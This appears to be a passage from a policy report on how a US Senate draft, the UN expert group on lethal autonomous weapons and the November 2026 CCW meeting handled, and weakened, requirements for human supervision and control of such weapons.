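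As the Arms Control Association describes it, the Senate text requires controls to exist but does not require proof that a supervisor can use them in time. The Patriot system of 2003 had operators, a way to abort missiles and a mode that waited for approval, so it would have met several of these requirements. The text's effect would depend heavily on what counts as "adequate" monitoring data. A strict evaluator could require that crews using the data stop a stated share of wrong engagements in a realistic exercise. The text makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that systems work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two thirds.

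The provision for a store of data on near misses could be the most useful one for judging supervision, because it could supply figures on how many wrong engagements crews stop. Those figures are missing for Patriot. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and wider use would make the figures more important. The text was still a committee draft when the Arms Control Association described it in its July/August issue. To become law, it would need approval from both chambers of Congress and the president's signature.

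The UN draft comes closer to the critics' standard because it says people should be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner". But it links this requirement to self-destruction with "and/or", so a weapon that nobody could stop during an attack would comply if it disabled itself afterwards. Even being able to stop a weapon instantly does not help if the supervisor has not noticed the error. The GGE on LAWS also wanted states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but did not say how to measure success. It worded most of these demands with "should", which is weaker than "must".

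The expert group adopted its final report in September 2026, after several states had weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among them, and notes that the report no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), from the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the report with the group's June draft. It finds that the final version dropped a cap on the number of engagements and a ban on using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. These deletions weaken the case for relying on advance limits, because the cap was the only limit in the drone example that held no matter how wrong the software was.

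The delegations disagreed about whether such wording was too demanding. Russia, India and Israel said it was unclear what terms such as traceability and explainability meant. Turkey called absolute predictability an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. The United States thought the ban on unforeseeable effects repeated a general duty to obey international law. According to Hankyoreh 21, Austria found the objections hard to understand, since the ban had been in the draft for a long time and reflected existing law.

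The group also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", which worried some delegations because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. Hours before the adoption, Turkey said the phrase should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the transcript of that meeting. On Turkey's reading, a state could comply just by setting limits in advance.

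The group's chair summarised the adopted text the following week, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to the chair, the text requires control and human judgement, specifies how people exercise them, and requires that people can understand the weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances. The summary includes no requirement for a state to show that a supervisor can stop a wrong attack in time. Russia said at the same session that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

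The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. A majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the proposal was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

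Jurist reports that the expert group now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and that states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The decision sets no requirements for supervisors. The group could still draft an instrument that requires crews to be tested, but any member could block it because the CCW works by consensus. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to seek binding rules elsewhere.
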